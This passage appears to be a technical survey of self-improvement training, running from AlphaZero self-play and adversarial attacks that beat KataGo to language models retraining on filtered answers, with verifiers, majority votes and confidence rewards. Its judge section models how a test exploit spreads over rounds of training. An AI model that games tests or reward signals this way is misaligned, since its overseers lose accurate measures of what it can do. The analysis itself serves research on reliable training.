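One remedy is to train each new version against a mixture of all earlier ones. If the player starts again from rock and switches to the newer choice whenever two replies are equally good, the sequence becomes rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock. The player still cycles, but more slowly, and the mixture gets closer to one third of each. After nine rounds, the best reply to the mixture gains only one point in nine games on average, compared with a point in every game for the best reply to the latest version. Because the mixture improves rather than the latest version, the loop has to keep its old versions. Scherrer and Lesner's player benefited similarly from cycling through old policies.

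For larger games, Balduzzi and colleagues tested ways of choosing the mixture of past players to train against. They used Colonel Blotto, a game where players divide limited resources between several battlefields, and a continuous version of it. Training against an equal mixture of past players did about as well as training against a Nash equilibrium, the mixture that no single past player can beat. Their own method did better still. It trained each player in the equilibrium mixture only against players it already beat or tied with, which encourages players to specialise. All three methods did much better than ordinary self-play.

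DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, used a league for the same purpose. Its main players trained against past versions and against opponents whose task was to find their weaknesses. A league takes more computing time than self-play because it trains many players. AlphaZero succeeded without a league, which suggests that chess, shogi and Go are mostly transitive at the skill levels it passed through.

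### Adversaries that beat KataGo

Go is not completely transitive, even among superhuman programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained players specifically to beat KataGo. Each adversary learned through an AlphaZero-style loop, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played older, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started winning. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights.

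The first adversary trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the computer scoring rules still favoured the adversary. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the attack against this repaired version and got a different adversary, which lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones, which they call a cyclic group, and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Against the original version, without the passing rule, it won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions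 per move, a setting at which KataGo is superhuman. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour per move on a fast home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary beats KataGo but is a weak Go player that loses to human amateurs, who in turn lose to KataGo. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from the game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training against them. The weakness is therefore unlikely to be specific to one network.

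In ordinary self-play, the network almost never lost games because of this mistake. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, and a player and its copy misjudge rings in the same way, so either is unlikely to build one and attack it. A network with a tiny average error can still misjudge a position badly enough to lose a game.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was already under way. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version searching 32 positions per move. But after further training, the adversary won again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues.

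| Defended program | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger cyclic group | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
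| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| New program with a vision transformer | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The non-cyclic "gift" attack leads KataGo to give up two stones and then find that it cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo's developer added examples of this attack and a newer cyclic attack to the training games in February 2024, but Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic adversary that beat the May version.

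In the nine-round defence, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It quickly learned to win over 95% of games against each attacker and stayed strong against the earlier ones. However, a new attacker that had never met the intermediate versions beat the final version, using less than 5% of the computation used to train that version. All the attackers used variations on the cyclic attack that a human would find about equally easy to answer. KataGo was apparently learning to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea.

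The vision transformer experiment tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, so it might handle a large ring poorly. A transformer can connect distant points directly, but the transformer-based program had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because playing against a single opponent of the same strength and style may discourage exploration, but they can't rule out a more general problem with neural networks.

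The defences did make attacks harder. Against the nine-round version, the new attacker's win rate fell to 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defences, so a way to find attacks with less computation might let KataGo learn from many more of them. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against populations of players, though they did not test this in Go.

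### What open reproductions found

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's code, so other groups had to rebuild it. Facebook's ELF OpenGo used 2,000 GPUs and reached superhuman strength in nine days. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that an earlier prototype beat four top professionals by 20 games to 0. The main run progressed less smoothly than AlphaGo Zero's, and the model's strength against other versions varied widely between stages of training, even after the researchers reduced the learning rate. ELF OpenGo largely followed AlphaZero, which did not have AlphaGo Zero's test match, and this may explain part of the difference.

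Self-play Elo, the usual rating, did not show some of these setbacks. It adds up the rating differences between successive versions, so it rises whenever a version beats the one before, even if it does worse against older ones. Comparing versions at shorter intervals also inflated the final rating. When Tian and colleagues calculated ratings from a tournament between all the versions, they found a drop in strength between training steps 300,000 and 400,000 that self-play Elo had missed.

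Early in training, the network overestimated White's chances of winning. Black therefore resigned games it might have won, and the training data filled with White wins that seemed to confirm the error. Training on equal numbers of Black and White wins broke this feedback loop. AlphaGo Zero had limited the risk by playing some games to the end.

Two volunteer projects had far less computing power than AlphaZero. Leela Chess Zero set out to reproduce AlphaZero's chess results. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) reports that training Leela Chess Zero took several months instead of nine hours, but the program still won the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019. Leela Zero, a Go program, is weaker evidence that self-play alone is enough, because it sometimes trained on data from stronger ELF OpenGo networks, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*.

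### The properties that carried the loop

Six properties seem to have kept AlphaZero improving: exact rules, a final score it could not influence except by winning, a search that chose better moves than the network alone, difficulty that adjusted to its skill, broad coverage of positions, and enough network capacity. Researchers have tested the search most directly. Most of the evidence for the other five comes from failures when one of them was weak or missing.

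Exact rules matter most for deciding who won. MuZero's search worked largely without them, but its actual games still needed them. ELF OpenGo had problems when resignations replaced real results. When the score depends only on the rules, a player also can't win by persuading a judge, but it can still win through anything the rules count, including technicalities, as the premature passes show.

The network can keep learning from the search only while the search plays better than the network does alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues checked this by testing a single MuZero network on *Ms. Pac-Man* with and without search, and it played clearly better with search throughout training. In ELF OpenGo, doubling the length of the search still added about 200 Elo points at the end of training.

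Keeping an opponent at the right strength can conflict with covering a wide range of positions. A copy of the player always matches its strength but shares its blind spots. Root noise and random move choices gave AlphaZero enough variety to become superhuman, but cyclic attacks on similar programs show that this variety still left large gaps. Training against a league of opponents or from unusual starting positions can fill some of these gaps, but it means playing some games against weaker or less relevant opponents.

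A network needs enough capacity to store what the search finds. Tian and colleagues concluded from the 200-point gain that network size was limiting ELF OpenGo's strength. The network was also slow to learn ladders, which are long forced sequences of captures that human beginners learn to follow move by move, and it never fully mastered them.

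## Language models that retrain on their own filtered answers

AlphaZero's search finds better moves than its network would choose alone. Most language-model loops have a simpler improvement step. The model attempts each problem one or more times, a checker discards the attempts that fail, and the model trains on the rest before trying the problems again. The answers that pass are better than the model's average output, but they are all answers the model could already produce.

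### STaR and ReST-EM

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and sets of questions with known answers but no worked solutions. In each round, they gave the model about ten worked examples and had it generate reasoning and an answer for every question. They kept the reasoning that led to the correct answer and fine-tuned on it. To avoid overfitting, they restarted from the original GPT-J each time they fine-tuned, then used the resulting model to generate the next round's solutions.

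STaR also uses the questions the model gets wrong, through a step called rationalization. The researchers show the model the correct answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads to it. They then remove the hint from the training example, as if the model had found the solution unaided.

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) describes ReST-EM, which drops the hints and samples more solutions. It drew 32 solutions per problem on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 64 on APPS, a set of programming tasks. It kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. The models were versions of Google's PaLM 2, and each round of training again started from the original model. A variant that continued from the previous round's model did about as well on APPS but transferred less well to another programming test.

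| Loop and task | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STaR, sums of up to five digits | 16 | 89.5% correct, from under 1% on two-digit sums |
| STaR, CommonsenseQA | until gains stopped | 36.6% to 72.5% |
| STaR, grade-school mathematics | 46 | 3.1% to 10.7% |
| ReST-EM, MATH, larger PaLM 2 | 3 | gain of 6.34 points |
| ReST-EM, APPS, larger PaLM 2 | mostly from the first | gain of 6.4 points |

Both loops soon gave diminishing returns. On MATH, ReST-EM reached 41% in its second round and 41.9% in its third. On APPS, test performance fell in the second round, although performance on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has only 2,342 training problems, compared with 7,500 in MATH.

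They also tested whether the extra rounds were needed. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%, so repeating the loop added at most 1.6 points over that. A difference this small could be noise, since the runs took too much compute to repeat and another of their tests did slightly worse with 4,000 questions than with 2,000.

The two teams reached different conclusions about how to get more training data. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more varied answers made GPT-J worse, because more of its correct answers came from faulty reasoning. Singh and colleagues sampled varied answers successfully, but found that hints led to more correct answers with faulty reasoning. Their model, PaLM 2, was much stronger than GPT-J, which may explain why its sampled correct answers more often had sound reasoning. In both cases the filter checks only the answer,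 so on CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options, a model that guesses at random passes 20% of the time.

### What filtering can add

Singh and colleagues derive what an ideal round does. Let p(y) be the probability that the model produces solution y, and let r(y) be 1 if the solution passes the check and 0 if it fails. With unlimited samples and a perfect fit to the filtered data, the new model is

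p′(y) = p(y) · r(y) / Σ p(y) r(y).

The sum runs over all possible solutions and equals the model's pass rate on the problem. Suppose a model solves a problem by one correct method 20% of the time and by another 5% of the time, and fails the other 75%. Its pass rate is 0.25, so the round multiplies each method's probability by four, to 80% and 20%. This eliminates the failures but leaves the first method four times as likely as the second. A method that started with probability zero would stay at zero.

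A second ideal round would change nothing, because every solution now passes. Real loops need several rounds partly because they draw few samples and fit them imperfectly, but more importantly because learning to solve one problem changes the model's answers to others. In STaR's arithmetic runs without rationalization, the model was generally poor at sums of a given length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. Each round therefore moved some problems from almost never solved to sometimes solved, and the next round could train on their solutions. In a run with rationalization that added longer sums partway through, the model also solved many sums of nine and ten digits, lengths it had never seen in training.

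This process stops when the remaining problems are too hard for any sample to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, the probability that 64 attempts all fail is

0.999^64 ≈ 0.94.

If a model solves a problem about once in 1,000 attempts, a filtering loop that samples 64 answers will usually get no training examples from it. With GRPO, 64 failures receive identical rewards, so every advantage is zero. A 95% chance of at least one success would take about 3,000 attempts. Across 1,000 problems this hard, 64 attempts each would produce a success on about 62, so a loop with many problems can still make slow progress. But easier problems would supply nearly all its training data.

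A pass-or-fail verdict on a hard problem carries little information. If the model is right half the time, learning whether an answer passed gives one bit. If it is right once in a thousand attempts, the average verdict gives about 0.011 bits, so 64 verdicts together give less than one bit. AlphaZero does not have this shortage, because its search produces a training target for every position.

Zelikman and colleagues introduced rationalization because the model in their loop eventually stopped solving new problems. On CommonsenseQA, rationalization added 8.5% of the training questions and raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On grade-school mathematics, it added only 0.5% of the questions and made little difference. The loop also needs a starting model with some ability. It did not work with GPT-2, an older and weaker model, even on arithmetic.

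### Sharpening

STaR and ReST-EM get information from an answer key or from program tests. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, ask how a model could improve without either, given that processing its own output cannot create information it lacks. They propose that a model may contain a good response that is hard to find by ordinary sampling. They define sharpening as any process that shifts probability towards the responses the model itself scores most highly.

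In the simplest case, the score is the log-probability the original model gives to the whole response. Calculating this score for a given response is easy, but finding the response with the highest score can be extremely hard. Suppose a model begins an answer with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. After A, it chooses evenly among three continuations, and after B, it always continues the same way. Each response beginning with A then has a probability of 20%, and the one beginning with B has a probability of 40%. Picking the most likely word at each step starts with A and so misses the most likely response.

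A sharpened model gives most of its probability to the highest-scoring response on nearly all prompts. Once that response has more than half the probability, picking the most likely word at each step always finds it. The model can then generate in one attempt a response that previously took a long search to find, much as AlphaZero's network learns to predict the moves its search would find.

How much this costs depends on how often the original model π already produces its best response, y*. Huang and colleagues measure this with the coverage coefficient,

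C = average over prompts of 1 / π(y*).

If the best response has a probability of 0.001 on every prompt, C is 1,000. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the original model and scores the samples needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C. Reinforcement learning can sometimes avoid this growth by exploring deliberately, but the proof of this needs further assumptions about the structure of the possible models.

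Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses per prompt and kept the one the model rated most probable. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat picking the most likely word at each step. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses also improved performance in the cases they tried.

Sharpening helps only when the responses a model favours tend to be good. One version of the method squares the model's probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If two possible answers start at 60% and 40%, one round changes them to about 69% and 31%, and a second round, starting from the new model, changes them to about 84% and 16%. As with training on majority votes, each round makes the model worse if the 40% answer was correct.

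The results of ReST-EM also look partly like sharpening. After training, the larger PaLM 2 scored 41.9% on MATH with one answer per question. The original model already scored 44.02% with a majority vote over 64 answers. Much of the gain from training could therefore be had from the original model by sampling 64 times as many answers. But the trained model scored 48.82% with the same vote, so training also improved on what voting alone achieved.

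### Entropy and a predicted ceiling

As a model concentrates on fewer answers, its entropy falls. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a simple curve to training runs in which nothing was done to keep entropy up:

R = −a · exp(H) + b.

R is the score on test problems, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Entropy can't fall below zero, where exp(H) is 1, so the curve predicts a maximum score of b − a. With a = 10 and b = 60, for example, the score is 32.8 at an entropy of 1, 43.5 at an entropy of 0.5 and 50 at zero. On this account, the model improves by giving up variety, and training stops helping when the variety runs out.

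Entropy falls because reinforcement learning mostly rewards answers that are already common. *PEAR* (2025) summarises the finding of Cui and colleagues that updates reduce entropy when they favour choices with both a high probability and a high advantage. With two options, raising the probability of the better one from 90% to 95% reduces entropy from 0.47 to 0.29 bits, while raising it from 10% to 15% increases entropy from 0.47 to 0.61 bits. Rewarding rare successes therefore widens the model's choices at first, but a loop with few samples seldom produces them.

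The ceiling applies only to certain kinds of runs, and researchers can change the curve by changing the training, for example by adding an entropy bonus. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds such a bonus to the advantage, capped so that it doesn't override the main reward. It found that rare solutions, and steps where the model checks or corrects itself, tend to occur where entropy is high. This is a correlation, though, and a model can also have high entropy because it is confused. Keeping entropy up helps only if some of the extra variety leads to correct answers.

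Another drawback of lower entropy is worse calibration, meaning that a model's confidence is a poorer guide to whether it is right. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy fell further were worse calibrated. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), STaR often improves accuracy but worsens calibration. This matters most for loops that use the model's own confidence to judge its answers, since each round can make those judgments less reliable.

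### Does training narrow what a model can solve?

Training a model on its own filtered answers can raise its chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) while lowering its chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64). Suppose the base model, before this training, solves each of ten problems in 20% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 20%, and its pass@64 is almost 100%. If the trained model always solves six of the problems and never solves the other four, its pass@1 and pass@64 are both 60%. The base model scores higher when each model gets five or more attempts per problem.

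In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu and colleagues (2024) called this kind of trade-off self-improvement reversal. According to Lin's summary of their results in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), repeated rounds of training raised pass@1 while the outputs became less varied and the models did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem. The gains came mostly on easier problems.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve problems they could not solve before. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one or a few attempts at each problem, but the base models solved more when both had many. Some of the base models' additional successes in mathematics could be lucky guesses, because wrong reasoning can lead to the right answer. But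 the pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess rarely passes all the tests.

ReST-EM is a counterexample. Singh and colleagues found that PaLM 2 trained this way had a higher pass@k than the original model at every k they tested, though its lead was usually largest at k = 1. It probably helped that they ran few rounds, restarted from the original model each time and kept up to ten different solutions per problem.

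*ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, argues that earlier reinforcement-learning runs were too short. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. They penalised the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, and periodically replaced the reference with a newer copy so that the penalty wouldn't stop the model from changing further. The trained model outperformed the starting model across a range of k, including on some tasks where the starting model failed every attempt.

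A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it. A solution with a probability of 0.001 has about a 77% chance of not appearing in 256 attempts, so some of ProRL's apparently new abilities may have been rare old ones. But the filtering formula describes each problem separately, and STaR's results on nine- and ten-digit sums show that practice on some problems can make others solvable. Yue and colleagues' results are compatible with ProRL's if short training on a narrow set of problems mainly concentrates existing ability, while long training on varied problems gives skills time to transfer. A proper comparison would use the same model, problems and number of samples, and change only the length of training.

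Another remedy is to change the reward. Lin cites work on pass@k training, which bases the reward on whether at least one attempt in a group succeeds. This puts less pressure on the model to make all its attempts alike.

### Lin's rise and collapse

Narrowing can leave a model with a higher score than it started with. Lin, a researcher at Meta, reports a more severe failure in which the score collapses. He trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to write programs that pass automatic tests. He used REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200, even though the tasks and the reward stayed the same.

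Lin attributes the collapse to over-optimisation, in which training first strengthens useful habits, then narrows the model to a few patterns that happened to earn rewards and damages its general ability to write code. This explanation fits the evidence on entropy, but Lin tracked only pass@1 during training and suggests monitoring entropy in future work. Penalties for moving away from a reference model did not prevent the collapse. In chains of three 50-step runs, the third run ended at 22% without a penalty, 8% with a fixed penalty and 0% with a gradually increasing one.

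The main experiments used chains of ten 20-step runs, which Lin calls campaigns. Each campaign starts from a model saved during the previous one. Lin compared three ways to protect the chain:

- Early stopping passes on the model saved at the highest score and ends the next campaign about three steps after the point where the last one peaked.
- Between-campaign memory compares each campaign's final score with its peak, then decides whether to continue as before, run a shorter trial or reject the result.
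- GRPO replaces REINFORCE as the update rule.

The table gives average pass@1 at the end of the chain. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, so each seed is a separate repetition.

| Method | 7B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE alone | 11.8% (5 seeds) | 4.9% (5 seeds) |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% (3 seeds) | 8.2% (5 seeds) |
| REINFORCE with memory | 13.8% (5 seeds) | 9.5% (5 seeds) |
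| GRPO alone | 20.7% (5 seeds) | 6.8% (4–5 seeds) |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% (3 seeds) | not reported |
| GRPO with memory | 20.4% (5 seeds) | 4.7% (4–5 seeds) |

For the larger model, early stopping and GRPO each roughly doubled the final score, while memory made little difference. Early stopping also used about 55% as much computing time as the unprotected chain. For the smaller model, memory did best. It beat plain REINFORCE on four of five seeds, with an average gain of 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 8.9).

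Scores still dropped within campaigns under GRPO. With the 7B model, the average gap between a campaign's peak and its end was 16.5 points under GRPO and 17.6 under REINFORCE. But with GRPO, the model carried more of its ability from one campaign to the next. Lin therefore expected GRPO and early stopping to work well together. The combination helped on two of three seeds, by about 3 to 4 points. On the third, the model scored 33–34% at the end of its eighth and ninth campaigns, then finished the tenth at zero.

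The protected chains lost less than the unprotected ones, but none of these averages exceeds the 25.0% that Lin gives for the untrained 7B model the chains started from.

The curve that rises from 25% to 81% and then falls to nearly zero comes from one seed. So does a test with Gemma-3-4B, a model from another family, which rose from 0% to 32.8% and returned to 0% in a single campaign. According to Lin's appendix, the score at each training step is the share of 16 attempts that pass on one randomly chosen problem, and trends are averaged over five steps. The score can therefore change with the difficulty of the problem even when the model hasn't changed.

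Lin's follow-up makes this concern more serious. He continued training from three points in the 200-step run. The continuation from the peak at step 50 ended at 81%, while the one from the supposedly collapsed model at step 150 ended at 0%. But the step-150 model's first score was 41%, and the two continuations averaged 27% and 24%. Those averages suggest a much smaller difference between the starting points than the final scores do.

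The scores in the ten-campaign chains are too fine-grained to come from 16 attempts, so they presumably cover more problems. Even so, the peak is the highest of up to 20 noisy scores, while the end is a single score, so some gap would appear even if the model's ability never changed. Lin also reports that 78% of the average drop happened in one step and calls this a cliff, but random variation between steps would look similar.

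The chains' results also vary widely between tests. After five campaigns without protection, the 7B model scored 12.3% on one set of held-out Python problems, half the untrained model's score. On another set, it scored 41.5%, higher than the 34.2% scored by an untrained 32B model. The experiments are good evidence that repeated training can be erratic and that the choice of saved model matters, but weaker evidence that collapse is the normal outcome.

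### Small models and spurious rewards

Much of the evidence on narrowing and collapse comes from Qwen models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Even ProRL started from a model based on Qwen. This is a problem because Qwen models can improve under rewards unrelated to correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on a set of 500 MATH problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points under correct rewards.

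Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so the gain must have come from something the model already had. Shao and colleagues point to its habit of reasoning in computer code, which became more frequent during training. This model tends to answer correctly when it reasons this way. The update rule can strengthen common habits even when the rewards are random. Llama and OLMo models, which lack this habit, generally gained much less from random rewards or got worse.

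A rise in a Qwen model's score is therefore weak evidence that a loop's judge is good. A useful control is to run the same loop with random rewards and count only the improvement beyond what those rewards produce. Findings about decline may also depend on the model family, since a method that strengthens existing tendencies will do more damage where those tendencies are bad. The early gains and later plateaus are not limited to Qwen, however, because STaR used GPT-J and ReST-EM used PaLM 2.

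Commercial laboratories have also made large gains with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* traces the approach to OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. These models show that training can still be useful when entropy falls, but not whether it created new abilities or made existing ones reliable. Larger models may also have less of a shortage of successful samples, because they solve more hard problems at least occasionally. In ReST-EM, the larger PaLM 2 model gained slightly more than the smaller one on both MATH and APPS, despite starting from a higher score.

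## Who judges the answers: verifiers, votes and self-assigned rewards

STaR and ReST-EM could filter their answers because people had already supplied answer keys or program tests. For problems without either, researchers have used judges trained on human preferences, votes among the model's own answers, and scores the model gives its own answers. These methods cover more problems, but they also make it easier for a model to be rewarded for wrong answers.

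### From exact checkers to the model's own confidence

The table starts with the judges that the model can influence least.

| Judge | What earns a reward | How a bad answer can earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | satisfying the formal rules of the task | the rules leave out something people wanted |
| Tests | passing a chosen set of cases | it works on those cases and fails on others |
| Learned reward model | a high score from a network trained on human judgements | it has features that the network overrates |
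| Majority vote | matching the most common of the model's answers | the model often makes the same mistake |
| Own confidence or grades | a high probability or a high mark from the model itself | the model is confidently wrong |

Exact checkers suit problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) gives the example of Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination can take a long search, but a calculator can check it immediately. The paper points out that such a checker stays equally reliable no matter how good the model becomes.

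Tests are also independent of the model, but they cover only some cases. A program meant to sort any list could pass five tests by storing their answers.

A learned reward model is usually trained on pairs of answers that people have compared, and learns to score the preferred answer higher. It can then score any number of new answers, but less reliably when they differ from the ones people compared. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds that such models are expensive to train and may give little guidance where the solver is already better than people.

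Updating the solver doesn't change how these three judges grade a given answer, but if the judge is a vote or a confidence score, each update changes the judge too.

The simplest confidence reward multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text, or token, in its answer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer scores 0.9^10, or about 0.35, and a 50-token answer scores about 0.005. This reward therefore favours short answers. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities removes that bias but favours repetition. The 50-token answer now scores log 0.9, or −0.105, and adding 50 repetitive tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, raises the score to −0.058.

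He and colleagues observed both failures when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on mathematics problems. Rewarding the product made its answers too short, and rewarding the average made them repetitive. Training was more stable with majority voting and with self-certainty, which rewards next-token probabilities that are far from uniform. Neither caused a collapse during the first pass through the data.

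### Why a small flaw matters in a long loop

Suppose 99% of a model's programs are correct and 1% use an exploit that always passes the tests. The tests also reject 10% of the correct programs, perhaps because of a strict time limit. If the model learns to reproduce exactly the programs that pass, each round multiplies the odds of the exploit by 1/0.9. The odds start at 1 to 99, so after n rounds they are

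(1/99) · (1/0.9)^n.

The exploit makes up 1.4% of the output after three rounds and 2.8% after ten, so a researcher could easily miss it. Its share exceeds half after about 44 rounds and reaches 91% after 66. By round 44, the pass rate has risen from 90% to 95%, while the share of all programs that are correct has fallen from 99% to 49%.

Reducing the tests' error rate delays the exploit more than making it rarer at the start. An exploit that started at one in a million would still reach half after about 131 rounds, only three times as many as one that started at 1%. If the tests rejected only 1% of correct programs, an exploit that started at 1% would need about 457 rounds to reach half. If they rejected none, its share would stay at 1%, because filtering would no longer favour it.

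Exploits spread faster when problems are hard. Suppose the model gets new problems each round and solves only half of those it attempts without the exploit. The judge then passes 45% of these attempts, and if the model's success rate stays the same, the exploit takes over after six rounds. A loop that keeps choosing harder problems therefore needs a better judge than a loop that practises on easy ones.

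A majority vote can go wrong without an exploit. Take the earlier case of a question with two plausible answers, where the model picks the right one with probability p. Three votes produce a correct majority if all three are right, with probability p³, or if exactly two are, with probability 3p²(1 − p). If training makes a single answer as accurate as the vote, the new probability is

p′ = 3p² − 2p³.

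Starting from 0.6, accuracy rises to 0.65 and then 0.72. Starting from 0.4, it falls to 0.35 and then 0.28.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two causes of a wrong vote. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a small sample may favour a less probable one. More votes fix only the second problem. If each vote has a 60% chance of being correct, the majority is wrong 35% of the time with three votes and about 2% of the time with 101. If that chance is 40%, the majority of 101 votes is wrong about 98% of the time. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the correct answer to a complex problem is often not the most common one.

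Voting can still raise a model's average score. If the model has a 0.6 chance of answering correctly on 60% of questions and a 0.4 chance on the rest, its average accuracy starts at 52%. Training then raises it towards 60%, the share of questions on which the majority was initially right. It stops there unless training on one question helps with another.

### The generation-verification gap

A model can improve by judging its own answers only if it is better at judging than at answering. Song and colleagues measure this advantage as the generation-verification gap. For a model f whose answers a judge g filters, it is

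gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering by g) − J(f),

where J is average accuracy. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and the judge accepts 48 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. Of the 64 accepted answers, 75% are right, so the gap is 15 percentage points.

To measure it, Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question and had the same model judge each one once. They tried several ways of judging, including one where the score was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", and others where the model reasoned in writing before giving a verdict or a mark from 1 to 10. Every model they tested gave 10 more often than any other mark.

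On grade-school math, the smallest models had almost no gap or a negative one. With some judging methods, larger models closed a greater share of the distance to a perfect score. On factual questions, the gap was below one point for every model, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either.

A computer can easily check a finished small Sudoku puzzle, but most of the models could not do so well enough to improve. Only the largest models gained much from filtering. For example, it raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B from 8.8% to 25.8%. Improvement therefore depends on whether the particular judge can check the answer, not only on whether checking is easy in principle.

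Song and colleagues then ran the loop for several rounds on Qwen-1.5 models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds at every size. Part of the first round's improvement came from learning the required answer format, which raised the score without improving the reasoning. Pass@k also fell at large k, which suggests that the judges rejected some rare correct answers.

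The 100-answer example shows why a gap can close before the model is perfect. If the judge always accepts the same 16 wrong answers, a model trained on the accepted answers produces only answers the judge accepts, so the next filter removes nothing and accuracy stays at 75%. If the judge's mistakes were random each time, a second round with the same error rates would raise accuracy to about 86%. Song and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The gap closed after one round when the model scored answers directly, and lasted longer when the model reasoned first, because reasoning makes its verdicts vary more.

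Combining different ways of judging helped a little because they made different mistakes. For Qwen-2 72B, each of the three methods alone had a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and requiring an answer to pass all three raised it to 3.65. The gap also grew with a stronger judge and shrank with a stronger solver, so a judge that never changes tends to become less useful as the solver improves.

### The solver-verifier equations

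In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) use the gap to predict a whole training run. They measure ability by uncertainty, so lower values are better. The solver's uncertainty, U_s, is the average of −log π(answer), where π(answer) is the probability the model gives to an answer it has sampled. The verifier's uncertainty, U_v, is the same quantity for the answer the model picks as the best of several, after discarding those it grades poorly. Training makes the model more likely to produce these chosen answers.

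The gap is G = U_s − U_v. Sun and colleagues assume that it drives both kinds of improvement:

dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b),

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b).

Here t counts passes through the training problems, and α and β set how quickly the solver and the verifier improve. The constants k and b describe how strongly the gap drives learning and how much of it remains when learning stops. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

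dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b).

If α is larger than β, the gap shrinks exponentially towards b/k. The solver's uncertainty approaches

U_s(∞) = [αU_v(0) − βU_s(0) + αb/k] / (α − β).

Suppose the solver's uncertainty U_s starts at 100 and the verifier's uncertainty U_v at 80, with α = 0.3, β = 0.1, k = 1 and b = 0. The gap of 20 halves about every 3.5 passes, and both uncertainties approach 70. The solver's uncertainty falls by 30, more than the original gap, because the verifier improves too. If the verifier didn't improve (β = 0), the solver's uncertainty would approach 80.

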